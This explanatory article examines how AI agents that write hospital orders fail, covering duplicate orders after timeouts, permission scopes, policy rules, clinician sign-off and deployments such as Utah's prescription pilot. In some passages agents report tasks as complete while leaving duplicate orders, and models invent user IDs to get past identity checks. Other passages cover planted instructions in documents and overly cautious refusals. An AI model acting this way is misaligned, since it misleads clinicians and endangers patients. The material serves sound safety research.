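The version check protects changes to an existing order, but it can't protect a new order, which has no earlier version to name. In *HTTP, Idempotency, and FHIR* (Davis, 2017), a developer ran into this gap, and another forum member pointed to If-None-Exist. The request identifier is the most misleading of the four because it looks like an idempotency key, but HL7 defines it only as a way to connect requests with logs and audit trails.

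Repeating a PUT can overwrite changes made since the first attempt. If a pharmacist lowered the dose between the two attempts, the second would restore the old dose. With another header, `If-None-Match: *`, the server writes the order only if it doesn't exist yet, but support for that header is optional too.

Servers may also check for duplicates when the request doesn't call for it. HL7 lets a server that finds a high-confidence match return 201 with the existing order, as though it had just created it. This helps prevent duplicates when an agent retries after a timeout, but it could also block a second dose that the agent meant to order. The agent's software should therefore compare the ID in the reply with the IDs of earlier orders.

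### Six kinds of tool failure

For MedToolFault, Zhan and colleagues tested agents on 255 of the 300 MedAgentBench tasks and set aside the other 45 for development. Of the 255 tasks, 60 require a write. Each agent attempted all 255 without faults and then made 806 runs with a fault assigned.

| Fault class | What goes wrong | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects a field name that used to work | 152 |
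| Temporary failure | The server returns an error once and then recovers | 255 |
| Stale evidence | A search returns an out-of-date result | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | A search returns another patient's results | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result contradicts the final one | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | The request times out, after taking effect in half the runs and without effect in the other half | 120 |

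The nine configurations came from eight small models, none above 14 billion parameters, because Qwen3-8B was tested both with and without extended reasoning. On tasks they could solve when no faults occurred, the configurations failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults. Zhan and colleagues' safeguard, MedGuard, raised safe success (a correct answer and only the right changes to the record) on these tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

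These gains come mostly from better reading of records. Only 120 of the 806 runs involve an ambiguous write, and in the rest the guard can help by repeating a failed search or discarding another patient's results. In a follow-up with four models, removing the part of the guard that handles ambiguous writes lowered safe success by 4.8 to 7.4 points for three of them.

Some of the gains were also measured on very few tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gained 20 points on the tasks it could solve without faults, but it could solve only 34. Across all faulted runs, its safe success rose from 7.6% to 13.5%.

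### How MedGuard decides whether to resend

MedGuard compares the record before and after the write. For a potassium order, the steps are:

1. Before sending the order, the guard searches for equivalent orders for the same patient and notes their IDs. Perhaps it finds order 881, from last week.
2. It sends the new order.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it repeats the search and compares the IDs.
4. If it finds exactly one new order, such as 902 beside 881, it concludes that the write worked and doesn't resend.
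5. If it finds only 881, it sends the order once more.
6. If it finds several new orders, or the search fails, it treats the outcome as unknown.

Without the first search, an agent that checked for a potassium order after the timeout could mistake last week's order for today's and leave the patient untreated.

The policies differed most clearly when a write timed out but had in fact taken effect. In 60 such timeouts, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning created 51 duplicates with an ordinary retry policy, five with no safeguard and none with MedGuard. The other eight configurations also created no duplicates with MedGuard. When the write had not taken effect, there were no duplicates under any of the three policies.

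An ordinary retry policy was therefore worse than no help. Many software libraries resend failed requests automatically, before the model receives any error, so a hospital should turn this off for orders unless the server protects against repeats. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini created no duplicates even without the guard, but they failed most of their tasks, so an absence of duplicates doesn't mean that the right order was in the record.

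Zhan and colleagues gave four models an explicit checklist for verifying identities, evidence and uncertain writes, but it generally worked less well than the MedGuard guard. GPT-OSS-20B reached 69.4% safe success with the checklist, 70.0% with no help and 92.2% with MedGuard. MedGuard also beat the checklist for Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, but not clearly for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Where the guard fails

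Higher safe success did not always mean fewer unsafe outcomes. This table gives safe success over all 806 faulted runs and the number of unsafe outcomes among the 202 runs that required a write.

| Model | Safe success, no guard | With guard | Unsafe outcomes, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
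| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

With the guard, Llama-3.1-8B left the record in an unsafe state in 86% of the runs that required a write. As with Phi-4-mini, the guard probably caused more of a weak agent's wrong orders to reach the record. Unsafe outcomes also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, which had the largest gain in safe success. A hospital can't assume that a guard that reduces duplicate orders will reduce dangerous orders overall.

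The before-and-after comparison also depends on two assumptions. One is that a new order shows up in searches immediately. When Zhan and colleagues briefly hid a successful write from the guard's second search, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs. This is unsurprising, because the guard is designed to treat a write as failed and send it again if the second search finds nothing new.

Such delays occur on real servers. Google Cloud warns that its FHIR service updates its search index separately, so new resources may be briefly missing from results. Other servers save search results and reuse them. In *Slot search returning outdated status values* (Peña, 2025), a developer using HAPI, the server software under MedToolFault, found that booked appointment slots still appeared as free. A reply said the likely cause was a saved result. The documentation for a Danish health system, ehealth-dk's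 *General Aspects of Interacting with Services*, gives a delay of up to one minute for repeated searches. Oracle's *search query result caching* describes the same kind of reuse.

Saved results are a particular problem for MedGuard because it runs the same search twice within a short time, when a server is likely to return the old answer. The reply to Peña suggests a Cache-Control header that makes the server run a new search. The header would not speed up a slow index. A slow index could also cause a conditional create to miss the first order and place a duplicate, since the server uses its standard search to look for that order.

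The second assumption is that nobody else is writing equivalent orders. Zhan and colleagues tested this by having another program add one at the same time. With the guard, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs, up from 3 without it, but 58 runs still ended in an unsafe state, partly because of what the other program wrote. Similarly, a doctor might order potassium while the agent is waiting for a reply to its own potassium order. If both orders arrive, the guard finds two new ones and cannot identify which is the agent's. If only the doctor's arrives, the guard wrongly attributes it to the agent.

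### Requests that arrive late

If a request is still in progress, an agent can't find its result by searching more carefully. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested frontier models in *Limbo*, a simulated set of office services. When a write had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. The rate was 56% when the first request was still in progress, since they checked just as carefully but found nothing.

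The paper proves that no policy based on checking alone can guarantee that an order takes effect exactly once. Suppose a guard waits ten minutes after a timeout, searches again and resends the order if it finds nothing. It has to resend eventually, or the patient gets no potassium when the first request has failed. But if the first request takes effect after eleven minutes, nothing the guard can observe before resending distinguishes it from a failed request, so the guard resends and the patient has two orders. A longer wait would still fail if the request took effect after an even longer delay.

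Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes completed the task without duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and few patients with sepsis could safely wait that long.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When the researchers let every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

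The software around the model should therefore create the key, store it and attach it to every attempt. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues showed agents the valid key along with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, always chose the valid key, but there is little reason to leave the choice to any model.

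### Reporting an unknown outcome

If the server offers no protection against repeats, the agent's remaining option is to ask a person. In *Limbo*, frontier models asked a simulated operator in 87% of the faulted runs where they could not look up a write. Their duplicate rate was 13%, compared with 28–31% when they could look up the write but the server did not protect against repeats. Agents created more duplicates with a search that could miss recent orders than with no search, because they trusted the results.

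A guard can make the agent less likely to ask the operator. With one guard in the study, the model was told that the guard would verify a write before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of late-request runs, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's search couldn't detect a late request either.

Staff can't rely on the agent's final report to find duplicate orders. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The software should itself record the timeout and send a clinician the patient's name, the drug, the dose and the time of the attempt, with a warning not to reorder before checking with the pharmacy. For an urgent drug, the clinician should get this information by phone.

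An order with an unknown outcome does much less damage if the agent can only create drafts. At worst, a retry leaves two unsigned potassium orders, and a clinician can sign one and delete the other.

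## Rules and permissions that limit what an agent can write

A hospital can limit an agent to writing draft orders by putting the restriction in its standing instructions or by programming the record server to refuse anything else the agent sends. A model usually follows its instructions, but it can misread them, stop following them during a long task, or follow a contrary instruction planted in a document. A permission rule runs in ordinary software outside the model, where the model cannot change it.

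Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a 26-billion-parameter agent on simulated airline bookings, with and without software that checked each call before it ran. The agent had the airline's policy in its instructions, but without the software, 66.3% of its calls that changed something broke the policy (36.8% on a looser reading of when the customer had to confirm). With the software, 2.6% broke it.

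Stronger models follow instructions better. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of airline runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. They argue that where one mistake can do severe damage, the average rate of violations matters less than whether the harmful action can be ruled out.

### Access scopes

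A program normally needs permission to use a hospital's FHIR server. HL7's *SMART App Launch*, part of the SMART on FHIR standard, expresses these permissions as short codes called scopes. According to *FHIR AuthZ Meetup* (Mandel, 2024), a scope specifies whose data, which type of resource and which actions it covers, and can include a filter. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for the actions create, read, update, delete and search.

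| Scope | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's results and measurements |
| `patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs` | The same, but only for vital signs |
| `patient/ServiceRequest.crs` | Read, search and create that patient's test orders and referrals |
| `user/MedicationRequest.rs` | Read and search the drug orders of every patient the clinician can access, but create none |

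An agent whose scope only lets it read orders can look up a potassium order. If the agent tries to place one, the server should refuse, regardless of its instructions.

HL7's *US Core SMART Scopes* recommends requesting the least access needed for the job. That was harder under the first version of SMART, which had only "read" and "write" permissions. According to Medplum's documentation for its own FHIR server, "write" covers creating, updating and deleting, so an agent that needed to add a potassium order could also delete one.

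Narrow scopes can make retries less safe. The safest way to repeat an order after a timeout is a conditional create, but on Medplum's server this also requires permission to search. An agent that may create orders but not search for them couldn't use it. Batches are another weak point, since one message can contain several requests. Under a draft of version 2 of HL7's *SMART App Launch*, servers should check each request in a batch. Hospitals should test that their servers do this.

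A scope can't compare a dose with a laboratory result. A scope that lets an agent create drug orders (MedicationRequests) allows an order for 300 mEq of potassium as well as one for 30. For some equipment, it may be sensible to give the agent no write access. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes software that lets an agent read data from medical devices and make proposals from a fixed list, but never change a device.

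### Limits on each request

Typed tools, like the ready-made ones in MedAgentBench v2, restrict a request to named fields such as the patient, the drug and the dose. A hospital can also leave out a tool. For example, an agent with a tool for ordering blood tests but none for ordering drugs cannot order a dose of potassium.

Further rules can check what the agent enters in the fields. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) includes a full set of such rules for MedAgentBench.

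**Dose and date ranges.** One rule rejects a drug order dated more than an hour from the benchmark's clock, which stops an agent from backdating it. A dose rule similarly sets a minimum and a maximum for each drug. For oral potassium, it could reject both 3 mEq and 300 mEq.

Under a **one-patient-per-session** rule, the software records the first patient the agent looks up and blocks requests about anyone else. This prevents the agent from switching patients by mistake partway through a task. But if the agent opens the wrong chart first, the rule blocks access to the right one. SMART's version is better because the record system passes the agent's software the ID of the patient whose chart the clinician has open, and a `patient/` scope limits the agent to that patient.

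**Required checks.** The user must confirm an allergy review before the agent can order a drug. The software looks for words such as "reviewed", "verified" or "none" in the user's messages, so a match does not show that anyone read the allergy list. A rule that searched the list itself would be stronger.

**Number of writes.** The potassium task needs two orders, so a limit of two would stop an agent stuck in a loop from placing twenty. Mondl and colleagues' software instead refuses any order that matches an earlier successful one. For drugs, it compares only the medication name, so if an agent ordered 300 mEq, noticed the mistake and tried to order 30 mEq, the software would refuse the second order.

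A crash in the rule-checking software blocks the agent's actions. This is the right choice for most orders, provided someone on the ward knows to place urgent ones by hand.

A hospital also has to decide what happens to requests that no rule mentions. Mondl and colleagues allow such requests. Eminovic and colleagues, in their simulated radiology department, rejected any claim about the status of a report or task if they had written no check for that claim. This default caused 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks their rules made. For drug orders, refusing is still the better default, because otherwise an agent can use any new tool that someone adds but forgets to write a rule for.

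In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose software to check requests in hospital coordination tasks. It can approve a request, return it for revision, veto it or pass it to a person, but it may never approve one while a doubt remains. They have demonstrated the design on past records but not in live care.

### Twenty-three rules on MedAgentBench

Hong and colleagues ran the main experiment on whether such rules work for clinical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so they had language models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 rules from a description of the agent and its tools. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms to the rules that would prevent them. No clinician wrote or reviewed the 88 rules.

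The researchers judged 31 of the 88 rules to be out of scope, for example because a rule concerned data storage rather than the agent's behaviour. Software could enforce 34 of the other 57. The rest, such as a rule that the agent remain neutral, called for judgement. Of the 34 enforceable rules, the benchmark already had one, and ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dose unit for each drug. They built the remaining 23.

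GPT-5 then attempted the 300 tasks in three set-ups: composing raw web requests, using eight typed tools, and using the same tools with the 23 rules. Its instructions always included all 88 rules. A language model played the clinician, so the agent could ask for confirmation. In another 50 tasks, the simulated clinician tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

| | Raw requests | Typed tools | Typed tools and rules |
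|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 39.0% | 23.0% | 0% |
| Unclear | 9.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Tasks completed | 64% | 59% | 67% |
| Unsafe runs with a manipulative user | 78% | 62% | 0% |

A run counts as unsafe if the agent broke at least one of the 23 rules, so the 39% includes runs in which the order was right but the agent skipped a confirmation. That figure is not an estimate of how often patients would come to harm.

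The zero violations in the third set-up follow from its design. In the first two set-ups, the rule software recorded violations without stopping them. In the third, it blocked every request that broke a rule, so no violations could occur, and Hong and colleagues did not measure them. The zero also applies only to the 23 rules. None of these covers dose units, so an order for 30 mg of potassium instead of 30 mEq would probably pass.

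The agent completed no fewer tasks with the rules, which is the more informative result. It completed significantly more than with typed tools alone (67% against 59%), although its lead over raw requests could be due to chance. Each set-up ran once, with a model that is now old. Hong and colleagues suggest that the refusals helped because the agent was told which rule each request had broken and could try again. This fits the results for MedGuard, which seems to have made one model perform worse by hiding the server's error messages.

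Blocking forbidden changes also helps customer-service agents complete their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes this to silent damage, since an agent that has made a forbidden change often can't complete the task correctly afterward. Yu and colleagues report that the study's four hand-written rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Agents can also get around rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that invented user IDs to get past identity checks, or took another unsafe route after a refusal. A rule's reliability therefore depends on the information it checks. One of Mondl and colleagues' rules lets an agent see patient data only if it states its purpose as "patient care", but any agent can state that. Yu and colleagues' software ignores the agent's claims and relies on tool results and the user's messages.

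### The same policy in Cedar

Writing 23 rules by hand is slow, and each hospital's policies differ. In June 2026, Mondl and colleagues tried to automate the work by having Gemini 3 Pro translate the 88-rule policy into Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules from Amazon Web Services. Cedar's tools checked the translation for syntax errors, rules that could never apply and conflicting rules, and another model compared it with the original text. Claude Opus 4.7 added rules drawn from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools.

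The most important rule requires a person's confirmation before any write. In simplified form, and for drug orders only, it reads:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
  !context.session.pending_write_confirmed
};
```

The first line applies the rule to everyone and everything. The conditions after "when" restrict it to requests that use the drug-order tool while the confirmation flag is not set (`&&` means "and", and `!` means "not"). Separate software reads the conversation and sets the flag when it finds a message in which the agent restates the patient's record number and date of birth, followed by the user's confirmation.

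Suppose the agent finds a potassium level of 3.2 and immediately orders 30 mEq. The flag isn't set, so Cedar denies the order. The agent then restates who the patient is, the doctor replies "CONFIRM", and the same order goes through. An order for 300 mEq would also go through, because nothing compares the order with what the doctor confirmed. The Cedar rule is therefore weaker than the policy, which calls for confirmation of the exact content.

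Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' three set-ups. Among runs that included an attempt to write, the rules blocked all 89 with raw requests, 79 of 84 with typed tools, and 85 of 86 that had already passed Hong and colleagues' rules. The last result shows that "0% unsafe" depends heavily on which rules are used to judge safety.

This result does not show that the Cedar rules are safer, because software that refused every write would also have blocked 89 of 89. To show safety, the study would have had to report how many right and wrong orders the rules let through, which it did not measure. It also did not measure whether an agent could still complete its tasks.

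The number of times each rule fired suggests that the rules are strict. Two confirmation rules fired most often, with 416 refusals each, and both depend on the same flag. The next rule, with 346 refusals, forbids any further request after a tool returns an error. Taken literally, it would prevent an agent from correcting a badly formatted date and resending the order, the kind of recovery that Hong and colleagues credit for their agent's higher success.

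The fourth, with 280, requires any priority stated on a test or referral to be "stat", meaning immediately. It comes from the tool code written for the benchmark. Another rule forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency, so the agent has to leave the priority blank when it orders a routine potassium test for 8 a.m.

Replaying old runs may make the rules look more obstructive than they are. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation and continuing, but the actions in a recorded run are fixed. Mondl and colleagues recognise the risk, and note that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

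### Finding out what a rule blocks

Rules written by a language model can be too strict or too loose. Yu and colleagues' model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the two tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could start. The clinical equivalent would be a rule that requires the agent to identify a patient before searching for them. In the other direction, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that without extra checks, generated rules dropped ownership conditions, such as "his or her own prescriptions", in 60% of cases and status conditions, such as "pending", in 44%. A rule meant to let an agent cancel only pending orders might then let it cancel any order.

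Automatic checks caught many of these defects. Yu and colleagues found that 36.7% of their candidate airline rules could not work as written, for instance because they relied on a field the tool didn't have. They then replayed the remaining rules over runs in which the agent had completed its task without any rules. In an earlier trial on another set of tasks, this kind of replay exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful runs.

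A hospital could do the same with past orders that pharmacists had checked and accepted. If a new rule would have refused a large share of them, the rule is probably wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend a related step, shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

Even well-written rules will block some useful actions. In a test on banking tasks, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This cut the success rate of planted instructions from 46.5% to zero. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (70.8% instead of 79.2%), though with 16 tasks the difference could be chance. One task the rule clearly blocked was paying a real bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. Similarly, a rule that an agent may order only drugs the clinician has named would stop it from obeying a malicious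 line in a referral letter, but also from following a specialist's sound recommendation in the same letter.

### Orders that pass every rule

An order that passes every rule described so far could still be dangerous, such as an order for 30 mEq of potassium for a patient with failing kidneys and a potassium level of 3.2. The agent's scope allows drug orders. The tool's fields are complete, the dose is in range, the date is today's, and the patient is the one whose chart is open. The doctor has reviewed the allergies and confirmed the order.

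A hospital could add a rule that blocks potassium orders when kidney function is below some level. It would then need separate rules for patients who take drugs that raise potassium and for patients whose kidney function nobody has tested recently. Each rule is easy to enforce once someone has thought of it. The ten rules that Hong and colleagues left out for lack of medical knowledge are of this kind, and pharmacists could write many of them.

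Rules also need numbers where clinicians use judgement. Wu and colleagues give the example of unstable circulation, which software might define as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury for more than 15 minutes. A patient with a pressure of 66 who is getting steadily worse would not meet that definition.

Eminovic and colleagues' eleven rules were sensible and caught real errors, but they reduced severe errors only slightly, if at all. In one case, an agent was summarising a scan that showed an unexpected clot in the lungs. It added a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray and listed that finding as already communicated, so a reader could have concluded that someone had reported the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The rules mostly check a statement's source, version and patient, and can't determine whether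 a plausible statement from outside the department is clinically right.

Those rules blocked an action 196 times, and 71 of those blocks were justified. The share of justified blocks was 73% for Gemma-4-31B but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent with the fewest severe errors. The numbers of blocks are small, but LLM judges have the same problem with accurate agents.

Because these rules can only block orders, they don't prevent an agent from omitting one that is needed, and stricter rules can cause more omissions.

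## Clinician sign-off and current practice

A hospital can limit the agent to drafting orders, which a clinician must read and sign before the pharmacy and the ward act on them. This check can catch wrong orders that pass every software rule, but how much it protects patients depends on how often clinicians notice that a draft is wrong.

### How a draft becomes an order

In FHIR, a request's status and intent fields determine whether anyone may act on it. The status gives the request's current stage, and the intent gives its authority. HL7 defines the intent "proposal" as a suggestion that does not authorise anyone to act, and "order" as a request that also authorises action.

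| Status | Intent | What it means for 30 mEq of potassium |
|---|---|---|
| draft | proposal | The agent is still preparing a suggestion |
| active | proposal | The suggestion is ready to read, but nobody may act on it |
| draft | order | The order is waiting for a signature |
| active | order | The pharmacy may supply the drug |

A program that checked only the status could mistake an active proposal for a live order.

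When a clinician signs a draft order, its status changes from "draft" to "active". But HL7 expects a request's intent to stay fixed, so a clinician who approves a proposal creates a new order that refers back to it. The hospital can then compare what the agent suggested with what the clinician ordered, even on a server that doesn't keep old versions.

The server has to stop the agent from sending "active" and "order" itself, and from changing a draft's status to "active". Otherwise an agent with permission to update orders could in effect sign its own drafts.

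Epic, whose medical-record software holds data on more than 325 million patients, plans to let outside agents connect in 2027. The company has not specified which clinical functions these agents will be able to use, according to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026). It is therefore unclear whether they could draft orders, let alone place signed ones.

Limits on the programming interface may not be enough to stop an agent from signing orders. Brendan Keeler, a health software consultant quoted by Deans, pointed out that software operating the screens can sometimes do more than software using the programming interface. An agent that works the screens under a doctor's login may be able to click the button that signs an order. A hospital should give such an agent its own account, without the authority to sign.

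### Wrong drafts that clinicians approve

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), twenty primary-care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and doctors may read a drug order more carefully than a message.

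Studies of older decision-support software support the same conclusion. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled several of them and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system made more errors with wrong advice than with none, but fewer with correct advice. An agent whose drafts are usually right could therefore reduce errors overall, even if clinicians sign some of the bad ones.

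No published study seems to have measured how often clinicians sign a language-model agent's wrong orders. Evidence from messages and older software makes it doubtful that a clinician's signature is enough to make an agent safe.

Later checks catch some of what the signer misses. The record system may warn about an interaction or a high dose, but clinicians override 49–96% of such alerts, according to *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006). Many overrides are reasonable, because the alerts often don't matter for the patient. But clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

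Pharmacists and nurses also catch some errors before they reach patients. In *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) studied medication errors that had harmed patients, or could have, at two Boston hospitals. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made in ordering a drug and none of those made in giving it. These figures are thirty years old, and Westbrook and colleagues' more recent trial, which counted prescribing errors of every severity, found a much lower detection rate.

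### A 2% error rate, before and after review

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 draft orders, 2% of them wrong, and clinicians catch 80% of the wrong ones. Of the 200 wrong drafts, they withhold 160 and sign 40. If they sign all the correct drafts, about 0.4% of the signed orders are wrong. In general, for an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*:

share of signed orders that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

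The result depends heavily on *c*, and *c* may change as the agent improves.

| Wrong drafts | Share that clinicians catch | Wrong orders signed, per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 40 |
| 2% | 33% | 134 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 40 |

The 33% is roughly the rate at which doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught errors in messages. In the last row, the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes but its reviewers have become less careful, so just as many wrong orders reach the pharmacy as in the first row.

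People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The size of the effect may differ for reading orders, but a clinician who has signed 200 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

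The calculation also leaves out two problems. The 160 patients whose drafts the clinicians withheld may still need treatment, so someone has to write a correct order in time. And clinicians can review only the drafts that exist, so a doctor may sign the potassium order without noticing that the agent didn't draft an order for the morning blood test.

### Reviewing fewer drafts more closely

Defenders of sign-off can reply that these results reflect badly designed review. On this view, clinicians catch errors if requests for review are rare, specific and include the evidence needed to answer them.

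There is good evidence that people pay less attention to requests they receive often. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. This is compatible with the results on baggage screening, which concern how rare targets are among the items screened. Clinicians should therefore receive few requests for review, and those requests should cover drafts in which errors are not rare.

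An automated detector can help by sending a pharmacist only the flagged cases, which leaves more time for each and a better chance of finding an error in it. However, the errors the detector misses get less attention than before, so this arrangement suits an order for a blood test better than one for potassium.

There is also some evidence for specific checks. In the trial by Adelman and colleagues, requiring clinicians to re-enter patient details reduced wrong-patient orders. Clinicians can click a sign button without completing any such check. For potassium orders, the software could require them to confirm the patient's latest potassium level and kidney function before signing.

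The laboratory results should appear beside the draft, because a doctor can't judge a 30 mEq dose without them. Showing the agent's own explanation may do harm. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Ghafouri's LLM judges did no better overall when they could read the agent's reasoning.

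No trial seems to have combined all three features and measured how many wrong agent-written orders clinicians caught. A hospital could measure this by occasionally inserting a draft order that is known to be wrong, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The software would have to stop any such draft from reaching the pharmacy if a clinician signed it.

### Products that read and products that draft

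The best-known connection between a general chatbot and hospital records is the one OpenAI made between ChatGPT and Epic in September 2026. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes it as read-only. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, but ChatGPT can't place orders, update the record or message the patient. It can access only the charts that the clinician already has permission to open.

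In OpenAI's own evaluation, physicians tested the system in 27 kinds of clinical work, such as medication reviews and handoff summaries. They rated responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians*. In about 39 evaluations, they did not rate the response safe. The evaluation covered answers about a chart, so it does not show how safely the same model would write orders.

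Epic's own tools are moving from summaries towards actions. Ergo Visit, presented in August 2026, gathers information from a patient's record and guides the clinician through an outpatient visit. Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first health system to use it (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). In October, Epic launched Connectors, which lets its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Hospitals can also connect agents they build themselves. A task in another company's application can also be a write, and cancelling it may require that company's help. Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*).

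Heidi II, launched in October 2026, uses agents that present finished drafts for a clinician to sign off (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks*). Its maker began with software that writes notes from recorded consultations. Heidi II can also prepare charts for a day's clinic, check referral letters, search a practice's whole patient list for overdue tests and immunisations, and operate record systems through their screens.

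The ten million in that title is the company's estimate of how many follow-up tasks its note-taking software identifies each week, not how many the agents completed. The launch figures include no error rate. Practices can also schedule an agent to work through all their patients automatically. A search for overdue tests could then leave a doctor with hundreds of similar drafts to approve at once, which is when review is likely to be weakest.

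None of these products is known to place drug orders in a hospital's record without a clinician's approval. The system that comes closest to acting alone is used outside hospitals, in Utah.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval in Utah

In January 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It excludes injections and controlled substances, and the AI can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

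The plan reduces human review in phases. At first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal. Doctronic will then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Sources differ on when full review can end. Drug Topics (2026) describes full review for the first 250 requests, while Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes it for the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Even 250 renewals without an error would only rule out error rates above about 1.2%, and if they covered many drug classes, they would provide very little evidence about any one class.

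After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had not yet renewed anything alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they would look like this:

- The AI recommends renewal for 720. The first physician agrees with about 655 and asks for more information on the other 65.
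- A second physician reviews those 65 and approves about 43, which leaves 22 that neither physician approved.
- The AI declines to renew 280 and refers them to a physician, who considers about 87 of these referrals overly cautious.

Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). In the pilot, the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. The second physician apparently reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the figures don't measure how many wrong renewals the first physicians approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

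Both the AI and the physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, both might miss it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without that access, agreement between the AI and a physician is weak evidence that a renewal is right.

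The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A renewal can therefore match the old prescription exactly and still be a mistake. But patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. About three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

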